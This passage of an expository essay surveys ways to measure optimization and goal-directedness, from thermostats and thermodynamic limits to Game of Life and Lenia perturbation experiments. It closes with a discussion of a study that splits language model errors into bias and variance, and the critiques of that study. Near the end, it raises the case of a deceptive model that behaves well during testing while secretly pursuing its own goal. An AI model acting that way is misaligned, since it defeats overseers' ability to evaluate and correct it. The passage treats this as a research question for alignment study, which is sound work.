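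In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) found a related limit on what such measures can add. They listed six properties one might expect of a measure of optimization based on a utility function. For example, it shouldn't depend on the function's arbitrary scale or zero point, and it should rise whenever expected utility does. They proved that any measure with all six is the expected value of the utility function on some chosen scale, with zero set at what would have happened by default. A clever choice of scale might still be informative, but they took the result as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure of this kind.

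Scott Garrabrant, another agent foundations researcher, proposed a measure that gives up one of the six properties. It scores a system by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the system did. The size of the change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the default chance of success is 50%, raising it to 90% scores 0.74 bits and raising it to 99% scores 2.33 bits. The system's other effects don't add to the score. This separates optimization from mere impact more clearly than most measures do, but one still has to supply a utility function that defines success.

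People seem to find it much easier to recognize a goal than to discover one. In the online version of the knotted rubber band experiment, few newcomers worked out the second person's goal. But when Willett and colleagues then suggested the right answer and showed the video again, 68% rated its likelihood of being correct as 4 or 5 out of 5. The study offered no false answer for comparison, so some people may have just trusted the researchers.

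### Inferring the goal from what the system corrects

An experimenter can work around this circularity by proposing several goals, disturbing the system and seeing which differences it corrects. Powers and colleagues describe a computer program that does this. It shows a ball that drifts sideways, changes shape and tilts, with a separate disturbance for each. A person chooses one of the three to hold steady for a minute, using a slider that affects them all equally. The program then calculates how the slider's position correlates with each, and it almost always identifies the one the person chose.

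The feature the person chooses to control is usually the one least correlated with the slider. To hold the ball's shape steady, the person must move the slider to oppose the disturbance in shape. These movements also change the ball's position and tilt, but they don't cancel the disturbances there. If the three disturbances are unrelated and equally large, the slider has a correlation of about 0.7 with both position and tilt, and close to zero with a perfectly controlled shape.

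The program chooses among only three candidates, whereas an animal might be controlling any of a huge number of variables, many of which normally change together. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change depth during the day. By using artificial lights, experimenters can vary light intensity separately from the things that usually change with it, and find that the plankton respond mainly to light. Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved for some other benefit, such as avoiding predators. An experimenter who observes which changes the plankton correct for would therefore identify their target, but not why they have it.

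A variable that a system corrects may be only a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect its final goal only through certain intermediate variables, it will appear at least as directed at those variables as at the goal. For example, someone who heats an empty house to 10 °C may care only about keeping the pipes from freezing. If an experimenter opens the windows, the person will restore the temperature whether they care about the temperature itself or only the pipes. If the experimenter drains the pipes, a person who cared only about the pipes will let the house get cold.

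The psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses a similar test on animals. As Okasha explains, a rat first learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the behaviour as a habit. For behaviour to count as goal-directed, he also requires the animal to adapt if a different action starts to produce the reward, though Okasha considers this too demanding. An animal passes both tests if it compensates for changes in the means but changes its behaviour when its goal changes, much as a thermostat corrects the room's temperature and responds to a new setting.

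Another approach is to look inside the system for a representation of its goal, which Okasha thinks is the most promising basis for an objective account. Such a representation may be hard to find. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, though the test was narrow because they were given only the raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge would show what the mouse is following, but not whether to call its goal "cheese" or "yellow things".

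An experimenter who doesn't know which variable sets the goal can still record all the likely ones. With a thermostat, for example, they can vary both the starting temperature and the dial, then plot the final temperature against the dial setting. The points gather near the line where the two are equal, which shows both that the system converges and what it converges on. That line is an attractor in the combined space of temperature and dial setting, and the dial setting varies freely along it.

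A cup of tea produces the same plot. Its temperature follows exactly the same equation as the thermostat's, with the temperature of the room in place of the set point. The two differ in how much energy it takes to change the target. Warming the tea by 5 °C takes about 5,000 joules, but raising its resting temperature by 5 °C requires putting about 300,000 joules into the air of the room. Changing a thermostat's set point by the same amount takes only a few thousandths of a joule. The iron ball above the electromagnets would pass this test too, since its switch needs only a light touch.

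## Why convergence in one place requires spread elsewhere

After a thermostat has reheated a room, a visitor can't tell from the thermometer that someone opened a window, but may be able to tell from the electricity meter. If a 50-cubic-metre room cools by 4 °C, its air loses about 240,000 joules. A three-kilowatt heater can replace that in about 80 seconds, using roughly 0.07 kilowatt-hours more than if the window had stayed shut. The temperatures of a disturbed and an undisturbed room therefore converge while their meter readings diverge. Physics requires that whenever a difference disappears in one place, a difference appears somewhere else.

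### Distinct states stay distinct

The laws of motion for a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, are reversible. In principle, one could work out the system's past as well as its future from an exact description of its present state. Two different states therefore can't lead to the same later state, because one couldn't then work out which of them the system had been in. If a closed system could start in any of 1,000 states, it could be in any of 1,000 states an hour later, and those 1,000 states can't all be in a target set of ten.

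Positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists measure volume in phase space instead of counting states. Phase space has an axis for every position and momentum in the system, so a single point describes the whole system. By Liouville's theorem, a cloud of such points keeps its volume as it moves. The cloud can bend and stretch, but if it gets thinner in one direction, it must get longer in another.

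Frictionless pendulums can seem to converge when their spread has moved from position to speed. Suppose someone pulls several one-metre pendulums aside by different distances, from 1 to 5 centimetres, and releases them together. Small swings all take the same time, so half a second later every bob is at its lowest point. But their speeds, which were all zero at the start, now range from about 3 to 16 centimetres per second. After another half second the speeds are all zero again, and the bobs are spread out on the other side.

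With friction, the bobs stop for good, and the differences between them pass into the motion of molecules in the air and the pivots. The Lorenz equations, in which every cloud of states shrinks, don't include these molecules. Two metal bars that started with different patterns of hot and cold may reach the same thermal equilibrium, but their atoms still move differently. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) write in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that information about the finest details can never be created or destroyed.

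The second law of thermodynamics, that entropy tends to rise, applies to descriptions that group similar states into cells. In Ebtekar and Hutter's version, a closed system can lose entropy only by chance, and the probability of losing more than n bits is at most 2⁻ⁿ, apart from small corrections.

### Swapping two bits

Two bits are enough to show how convergence in one place requires spread elsewhere. Suppose a system consists of one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller has one memory bit, which always starts at 0. The controller swaps the values of the two bits.

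| System before | Memory before | System after | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system is now certain to be 0, and the memory is random. The pair has one bit of entropy both before and after the swap, and a second swap would undo the first.

Ebtekar and Hutter divide the process into measuring and acting. The controller first flips the memory bit if the system bit is 1, which copies the system bit into the memory. It then flips the system bit if the memory bit is 1, which always leaves the system at 0. Both steps are reversible, but clearing the memory afterwards would not be, because it would turn two possible states of the pair into one. The controller therefore needs a fresh blank bit for every random bit it removes, since reusing the old one would only exchange one random bit for another.

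### Three ways to pay

In a LessWrong post that grew out of work with Ebtekar, Daniel C describes three ways an agent can make part of the world converge without breaking these rules.

The agent can release heat into the surroundings, as an air conditioner does when it cools a room and warms the street. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that clearing a memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 20 °C that is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Narrowing a room's temperature from a range of 4 °C to one of 0.03 °C removes about 7 bits of uncertainty, which would release at least 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The heater in the example used about 10²⁵ times that much energy.

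*Maxwell's Demon* (2026) reports the objection that nobody has proved Landauer's principle independently, and that using it to defend the second law is therefore circular. Ebtekar and Hutter derive a version from reversible dynamics, but they assume that the future of the coarse description depends only on its present state, and it is an open problem when real systems come close to that. This dispute is about how much energy it takes to erase a bit, so it doesn't affect the argument from two bits, which needs only reversibility.

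The second way is to record the disorder in the agent's memory. The classic example is Maxwell's demon, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined in 1867 as a "very observant and neat-fingered being" (quoted in Parrondo 2023, *Thermodynamics of Information*). In Daniel C's version, the demon guards a small door between two halves of a box of gas and lets molecules pass only from left to right. Eventually every molecule is on the right, and you can no longer tell from the gas alone whether a given molecule started there or came through the door. Since the laws are reversible, that record must exist somewhere, in this case in the demon's memory. Sorting a million molecules that started on random sides fills a million bits of memory.

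If the starting arrangement has a pattern, the demon may need less free memory. For example, a line or two of code can describe a million molecules that alternate between left and right. Daniel C therefore measures disorder by algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest program that describes a state. The usual measure requires a probability distribution, and it would be strange if the demon's free memory depended on an observer's beliefs. Algorithmic entropy depends on the choice of computer, but Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even two computers needing a 12-gigabyte program to translate between them would disagree by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That difference is negligible for a room full of gas, though not for a memory of a few thousand bits.

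The third way is to use information that the agent already shares with the system. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, or 226 bits of entropy. Someone with a list of the shuffled order can restore the original order with the cards face down. This adds no entropy anywhere, because the list and the pack together have 226 bits both before and after the sorting. But the list differs from one shuffle to the next, so it already contained the spread before the sorting began.

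These three methods are stages of one process. Measuring a system creates shared information, using that information makes the system more ordered, and clearing the memory for the next round releases heat. A device with limited memory will therefore have to release heat if it runs for long enough.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller also needs enough different responses. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, explained why with a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player chooses a row of a table, which stands for a disturbance. The other sees the choice and picks a column, which stands for a response, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so the second player must use different columns to get the same outcome in different rows. With nine rows and three columns, each outcome can cover at most three rows, so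 the second player's responses to all nine rows must produce at least three different outcomes.

For example, take the room that loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, and suppose the outside temperature can be any whole number from 0 to 8 °C. A heater with settings of 600, 750 and 900 watts can keep the room 12, 15 or 18 degrees warmer than outside. The best plan uses the high setting from 0 to 2 °C, the middle one from 3 to 5 and the low one from 6 to 8, so the room ends up at 18, 19 or 20 °C. No plan can reduce these three outcomes to two, and holding the room at a single temperature would take nine settings.

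If we measure variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law is

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In the example, the minimum is about 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 bits. Ashby points out that no new invention could overturn the law, because it is a fact about tables, not machines.

Ashby's result depends on the rule against repeats within a column. A marble in a bowl has no responses to choose from, yet it reaches the bottom from every side. Ashby allows for this by lowering the minimum by log k if a fixed response already brings every k disturbances to the same outcome. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* criticizes a popular version that drops this correction, under which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. A bacterium looking for food, for example, copes with a complicated environment even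 though it can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement.

### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

Even a heater with nine settings is no use if it can't tell which one the weather calls for. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, showed how much this information is worth. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's action. Then

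H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C)

The left-hand side is the reduction in the system's entropy. ΔH(blind) is the largest reduction a controller could achieve with the same actions if it chose them without regard to the state. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. Each bit of information can therefore allow at most one extra bit of convergence.

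Suppose a controller can either flip a random bit or leave it alone. Without a sensor, it can't make the bit less random, because a flipped random bit is still random. With a perfect sensor, it can flip the bit only when the bit is 1, so the bit always ends at 0 and the controller has removed one bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also consider a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, so is the final bit, which then has 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, equal to the information the sensor supplied.

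We can see why the bound holds by sorting the runs into groups according to the action the controller took. Within a group the action is always the same, so the controller can't narrow the outcomes more than a blind controller could. Its only advantage is that each group starts with a narrower range of states than all the runs together, and the mutual information measures how much narrower on average.

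This lets the perturbation test distinguish convergence that requires information about the state from convergence that doesn't. A cup of tea converges without using any information, so its convergence is within what a blind controller could achieve. If a process reduces entropy by more than any blind controller could, its actions must carry information about the state.

The bound can greatly understate how much information was used. *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, describes a game that starts with a random string of five bits. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the fifth reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit, so an observer can infer that the first player used at least 1.17 bits of information, although that player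 actually used 4. If the game uses only strings that end in 1, the same player removes all 4 bits of entropy, and the observer can infer at least 3. The choice of disturbances therefore matters as much as their number.

The blind term can be very large because it is the maximum over every possible distribution of starting states. Suppose a building crew has a bulldozer. The crew can flatten the site without knowing what is on it, and doing so leaves almost no variation, so the blind term is huge. The crew may need a great deal of information to build a house, but we couldn't tell that from the bound.

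When disturbances never stop, the controller needs a steady supply of information. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves that this information must arrive at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to grow if control stopped. For a bit that flips by itself once a second on average, keeping it at 0 for 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits per second. The minimum rises to 2.5 bits per second for 90% of the time and 6.5 for 99%, and it grows without limit as the target approaches 100%.

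### Where to draw the boundary

If an experimenter records only the room's temperature, the effect of the open window disappears from the data. If they also record the electricity meter, some of the effect is still visible an hour later. A record of every molecule inside and outside the house would preserve all of it. The thermostat behaves the same way in all three cases, so the result of the perturbation test depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary and how much detail they record inside it.

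Liouville's theorem also explains why Flint's builders would fail the size condition if we counted microscopic states. If every state in a basin ends up in the target set, the target set must have at least as much volume as the basin. Anyone who claims that a system converges therefore has to say which variables converge.

It also follows that every process that steers many starting states to one outcome leaves differences somewhere else. When a thermostat brings a room to the same temperature from different starting temperatures, it uses different amounts of energy, so identical starting readings on the energy meter become different final ones. This spread is not evidence for or against a target, because even a perfect controller would produce it, and so does cooling tea, which releases more heat into the air the hotter it starts.

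Finding where a missing disturbance reappears could help an experimenter identify the part that is correcting it. In Powers's experiment with three cursors, the disturbance missing from the steady cursor showed up in the position of the control stick. Differences that end up as heat are less helpful, because the heat soon mixes with the surroundings.

### Systems that run down

A closed system can't offset convergence in one place with spread elsewhere forever. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint concedes that there are in this sense no optimizing systems, because everything in a sealed chamber eventually runs down. Flint doesn't consider this a serious problem, since people call a thermostat a temperature regulator without adding that it will fail before the end of the universe, but still offers two ways to repair the definition.

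One repair is to assume that power comes from outside. This makes the system open, so its states can converge. But the system also needs somewhere to release heat. In a perfectly insulated 50-cubic-metre room, a one-kilowatt appliance would warm the air by about one degree a minute, and an air conditioner running entirely inside the room would only make it hotter.

The other repair is to say that a system optimizes up to some time T. The system can then stay closed, but the experimenter has to choose T before seeing the results. Suppose the heater runs on a ten-kilowatt-hour battery and needs one kilowatt to hold the room at 20 °C. Without a disturbance, the battery lasts ten hours. If someone opens the window early on, the room soon returns to 20 °C, but the battery runs out nearly four minutes sooner. The disturbed and undisturbed rooms are therefore at the same temperature if T is nine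 hours, but the disturbed room is colder if T falls just after its battery runs out.

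## Perturbation experiments on cellular automata and AI models

Most of the systems so far have been everyday objects or a few lines of arithmetic. Cellular automata are simulated grids whose cells change by fixed local rules. Experimenters can use them to run the perturbation test on a more complex system while still controlling every cell. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

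The rules of Conway's Game of Life aren't reversible, so a difference between two boards can disappear without reappearing elsewhere. A board with one live cell and an empty board both become empty on the next step, and the result doesn't show which board came before it.

### Robustness in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar turn two of Flint's ideas, robustness and retargetability, into definitions for the Game of Life. They call any state of the infinite board a pattern. A pattern p with finitely many live cells represents the agent, and another pattern c, the context, represents its environment. To form the combined board c(p), they copy p onto c with a one-cell margin around p's live cells, leaving the rest of c unchanged.

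A target is a set P of boards, and a run achieves P if the board belongs to P at some step. The definition of robustness is then:

p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in the set C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P.

The different contexts in C take the place of perturbations. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which the statement is true. One can also hold C fixed and look for the smallest P, which indicates the pattern's apparent target in those contexts.

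An eater, for example, is a small pattern that can destroy a glider and then return to its original shape. A glider is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the board. If C contains boards on which gliders approach the eater along suitable paths, and P contains only the board with the eater alone, then the eater is robust for P within C. Krakovna and Kumar match this and other Life patterns to Flint's examples.

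| Life pattern | Counterpart among Flint's examples | Does it count as optimizing? |
|---|---|---|
| Block, a stable square of four live cells | A bottle cap | No |
| Glider | An orbiting satellite | No |
| Eater | A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley | Yes |
| Hypothetical eater that roams the board in search of patterns to destroy | The same ball with a robot to help it | Yes |

The block is harder to classify than the table suggests. Deleting any one of its four cells leaves an empty cell with three live neighbours, so the missing cell comes back at the next step. But if a live cell is added against one of the block's sides, the whole pattern disappears after four steps.

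Achieving a target is a weak requirement. If the target is "the board contains a glider", then placing a glider in any context achieves it immediately, even if something destroys the glider one step later. A stricter version requires the board to meet the target at every step from some point onward. Krakovna and Kumar point out that the two versions agree for any target that, once met, stays met.

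All the disturbances in this definition are present from the start. A collision at step 50 has to come from something already on the board, such as a glider that is 50 steps away. This means the experimenter never has to intervene during a run, but it probably excludes some disturbances, as someone concedes in a reply under the post. For instance, Life has arrangements of cells that no earlier board can produce, so only someone outside the system could put one next to p in the middle of a run.

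A pattern p is retargetable for a collection of targets if there is a single set of contexts C such that, for every target P in the collection, a small change to p makes it robust for P within C. One example is a glider gun, because rotating it can send gliders into any quarter of the board. Another is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer, whose output changes with the input on its tape.

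Whether these changes are small depends on the measure, and Krakovna and Kumar do not settle on one. Rotating a gun takes only a few words to describe but moves nearly all of its live cells. Changing the Turing machine's input is small by every measure they consider.

They also suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. A draught can't turn a thermostat's dial, but a Turing machine's input tape lies on the same board as everything else, so a passing glider might rewrite it. The machine would then compute the wrong thing just as reliably as before.

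### The empty board

Krakovna and Kumar counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few scattered live cells soon die and leave it empty again, but they later withdrew the example. Any finite pattern recovers in the same way from cells that die without touching it. For example, if someone adds a lone live cell far from a block, the cell dies at the next step and only the block remains. So if the empty board is an optimizing system, every finite pattern is one too, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

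This is the problem of dummy variables that reset themselves, which a commenter had raised against Flint's definition. The empty parts of the board enlarge the basin without enlarging the target set. Requiring a small target set doesn't help, since the target can be a single board.

One reader accepted that every finite pattern would count as an optimizing system. The reader imagined people going about their lives on Earth while two planets collide in a star system 20 light-years away. The universe as a whole reliably reaches a state in which the planets have collided, whatever the people do. The reader suggested dividing such a universe into independent optimizing systems and studying each separately.

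Comparing the board with and without the pattern is more informative. The lone cell dies even without the block, so the block doesn't cause its disappearance, whereas the glider would travel forever without the eater.

### Sixteen million disturbances to a glider

A glider is small enough for an experimenter to test every possible state of its immediate surroundings. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, treated a glider as its live cells together with the dead cells that must surround them. The 24 cells just outside this region can be live or dead in 2²⁴ (16,777,216) combinations. Beer tried every combination on each of the glider's two basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket, and checked whether a glider was still there after one update.

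The disturbance destroyed the wedge in 99.57% of cases and the rocket in 99.87%. The wedge survives roughly 72,000 combinations and the rocket roughly 22,000. Some of these have no effect on the glider. Others change its shape, orientation or handedness (whether it is a left- or right-handed version), which can send it along a different diagonal. Beer sorted the survivable disturbances into six classes by the change they cause.

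*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, a follow-up by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, also includes the next ring of cells, because they help determine the states of the cells that a moving glider enters. Of about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ configurations with a glider in the middle, only about 0.13% still have one at the next step.

These survival rates, like any basin stability, depend on which disturbances the experimenter includes. The study counts all combinations equally, so a typical disturbance puts about 12 live cells around a pattern that has only five. A glider crossing a nearly empty board would rarely meet a disturbance that severe. The study still confirms that a glider has no tendency to return to its old course, since even one that survives may travel in a new direction.

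### Hiding parts of the grid from Lenia creatures

Lenia's creatures survive disturbances much better. In Lenia, cells can take any value from 0 to 1. At each step, a fixed growth function converts a weighted average of the values around each cell into an increase or decrease in that cell's value. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon and colleagues (2025) searched for Lenia patterns that move and withstand outside disturbances. Cool and colleagues instead took four stable, moving creatures from an existing catalogue and tested what happened when parts of the grid gave them no information.

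The calculation counts an empty cell as zero in its neighbours' averages, but it leaves out a hidden cell and increases the weights of the visible cells to compensate. If a third of the total weight falls on hidden cells, the weight of each visible cell is multiplied by 1.5.

Cool and colleagues placed each creature at the centre of 10 environments with different arrangements of hidden regions. In each environment, they started it in 360 different directions and ran each simulation for 2,000 steps, for a total of 14,400 runs.

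To decide whether a creature had recovered, they needed a measure of distance that ignores its position and direction. They listed the values of all active cells from highest to lowest, shortened the lists or padded them with zeros to a common length, and averaged the differences between corresponding entries. This average is the Wasserstein-1 distance. For example, the distance between the lists 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 is 0.1, the average of 0.1, 0 and 0.2.

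Undisturbed creatures also fluctuate slightly, so Cool and colleagues took 5,400 snapshots of each one and calculated a typical list of values. They used the largest distance between any snapshot and this list as the limit of normal variation. They counted a creature as recovered if its average distance from the list over five consecutive steps fell below the limit, and as dead if its cell values added up to less than 0.01. In the remaining cases, the pattern had spread out of control or turned into something else.

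The measure ignores how cells are arranged, so a scrambled creature would have a distance of zero from the original. Cool and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the measure reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. Cool and colleagues call this agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown. To find out how it worked, they placed a permanent hidden patch, three cells by three, at each active cell of a creature's body in turn and mapped the creature's responses.

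| Creature | When it met a hidden region | When a small patch of its body was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| O2u | Turned away, most effectively if it approached at an angle | Died if the patch was at the centre of its leading edge or in its core; turned, sometimes by nearly 180°, if the patch was just ahead of these areas |
| K4s | Followed the edge and then shot off in a new direction, or changed shape and came out the opposite way | Died at a few places; nearby patches could cause very different turns |
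| K6s | Often travelled along the edge | Never died, but sometimes exploded or changed form; turned only weakly |
| S1s | Died | Died if the patch was almost anywhere along its front |

Hiding a patch on one side of a creature generally made it turn toward the other side. S1s was too fragile to benefit, because a hidden region ahead of it usually reached the lethal places first.

### Shape returns, heading doesn't

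A creature that recovers regains its shape but may head in a new direction, which Cool and colleagues call partial equifinality. Lenia's rules treat all positions and directions alike, so the creature's attractor includes every position and heading, and nothing pulls the creature back to its old course.

Large turns happened only when recovery was slow and the creature became badly distorted, though many such recoveries produced hardly any turn. Patches caused the largest turns in places next to those where they were lethal. From this, Cool and colleagues infer that a creature makes a large turn when a disturbance pushes it close to the edge of its basin of attraction. They didn't map the edge because there are too many possible grid states to search. The slow recoveries support their inference, since systems often take longer to return when they are near an edge.

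The creatures' shapes converge but their headings don't, so whether an experimenter reports convergence depends on which of the two they record. Similarly, when an owner puts twenty books back on a shelf in any order, the books all return to the shelf but their order may change. The order of the books affects nothing else, whereas a Lenia creature's change of heading helps it keep its shape. If O2u recovered its old heading along with its shape, it would travel straight back toward the hidden region that had disturbed it.

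This makes it hard to say what the creature's target is. It avoids hidden regions, but it starts to turn only once they begin to affect it. Cool and colleagues stress that the same dynamics could have turned it toward the danger instead. They suggest that its goal, if it has one, is to persist as a recognizable pattern, although Heylighen's restriction to systems far from equilibrium would rule that out. They tested only four creatures with one kind of disturbance, and don't know why disturbances cause turning under some rules but not others.

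### Splitting a model's errors into bias and variance

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so asking a model the same question many times is a mild form of perturbation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Hot Mess of AI* to test whether models fail by doing the same wrong thing each time or by doing something different each time.

They divided errors into two parts:

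error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely the individual results scatter around their average. Suppose three thermostats are all meant to bring a room to 20 °C. The table shows how the error would divide into bias and variance for three sets of results.

| Final temperatures (°C) | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
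|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 21, 23, 25 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 17, 20, 23 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. For a set of questions, they divide the total variance by the total error. Multiple-choice answers have no temperatures to average, so for those they mainly used a version of the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

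The experiments, run in summer 2025, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related attitudes. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt also varied between attempts.

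Across these tasks, the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a clearly higher variance share than the shorter half, although the two halves had similar accuracy.

Model size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their variance share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves downhill to a function's minimum, much as Flint's square-root program does. Larger models ended closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

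Raising a model's reasoning setting slightly lowered the variance share for all models except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it more predictably. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't go back and try each action 32 times.

### Dynamical systems and optimizers

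Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect such inconsistency. The first is that errors accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, just as the spread of a random walk keeps growing. The second is that language models are dynamical systems that don't act as optimizers unless trained to. They say that systems that optimize one fixed objective have measure zero among all possible dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one. In a blog post about the study, they add that the number of constraints needed to keep a system moving toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of variables.

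The contrast between dynamical systems and optimizers is misleading by Flint's definition, since an optimizing system is a dynamical system with a particular kind of attractor. The measure-zero claim also depends on requiring one exact objective. For example, a rule might replace x with ax + b at each step, with a chosen at random between −2 and 2 and b between −1 and 1. Half of these rules converge on a single point from every starting value. The probability that this point is exactly zero is nil, but one rule in twenty converges on a point within 0.1 of zero. The perturbation test requires only that a system reach a small region, which isn't a measure-zero property.

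Even so, reaching a small region gets much harder as variables are added. With 100 independent variables that each follow a random rule of this kind, the chance that all of them converge is about 10⁻³⁰.

But developers don't pick models at random, as RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, quoting a reply from Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, answered that this was the point, because almost every useful property is hard to train into a system. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to pursuing a goal effectively and to pursuing the right goal. It gives no reason to expect training to achieve one before the other, so experiments have to settle that question.

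### A consistent error need not be an aim

If a model gives the same wrong answer 30 times, its error is all bias. Hägele and colleagues compare failures of this kind to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but the model may instead have learned a false fact or be unable to do the task. RobertM objects that the small models in the downhill experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, so the bias is not evidence of what they were aiming at. A broken model that gives the same output whatever the question would also have no variance, and Sohl-Dickstein agrees that it would be perfectly coherent by this measure.

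Changing the situation would help to separate these explanations, whereas asking the same question again would not. Suppose a model always chooses answer B. If the experimenter reorders the options and the model still chooses B, it has a habit of picking that letter. If it chooses the same answer as before under its new letter, it may simply believe something false. To show that the model is aiming at an outcome, the experimenter would have to block its usual route to that outcome and see whether it finds another.

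A model can have an aim even if its variance is high. One commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games, such as matching pennies, is to randomize, so a perfect player could score as incoherent. RobertM adds that a model secretly pursuing its own goal might behave well during testing, and its few errors could then be mostly variance. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a deceptive model belongs with the bias-dominated failures, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but researchers would have to measure it in situations where it does.

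The variance share also doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a very small variance and an even smaller bias would have a share close to 1, and RobertM doubts that this should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein thinks it should, because any wrong goals the model pursued would differ from one run to the next.

David Johnston, another commenter, makes the best case for treating the results as evidence about aims. A model that was very good at achieving things but had the wrong objective would usually fail consistently, since it would have no reason to vary its actions. Frequent inconsistent failures therefore count slightly against the idea that training produces such models. Johnston calls this "extremely weak evidence" about far more capable systems, which seems right. In the same discussion, a co-author of the study accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and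 that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* criticizes the result about longer reasoning. It argues that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. Longer attempts at the same question would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still be real, but it would reveal less about the models. A third reply, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

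### Do larger models vary more?

The most damaging criticism concerns model size. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) ran invented sets of answers through the original study's code. Each set had nine answers to a three-option question.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8, all the same | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 of each kind | 0.940 |

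A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score for incoherence, above one that answers at random. If a model's most common answer is correct, its bias is practically zero, so any errors it makes count as variance. The problem remains if the formula uses squared differences instead of logarithms, in which case the first two rows would score 0.89 and 0.11.

A made-up example shows how this can produce a trend. Suppose two models answer ten questions nine times each. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions and gets each of the others right six times. The large model is always right on five questions and gets each of the others right eight times. The large model makes fewer errors (5 compared with 60) and departs from its most common answer less often (5 times compared with 15), but its variance share is higher (1 compared with 0.25).

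These scores correctly describe the kind of error each model makes, since the large model has no consistent errors left, but they don't show that larger models behave less consistently. Graham and colleagues reanalysed data from three model families using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed. By these measures, the largest model in every family was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest questions. This undercuts the claim about size, but they didn't test the finding about longer reasoning in the same way.

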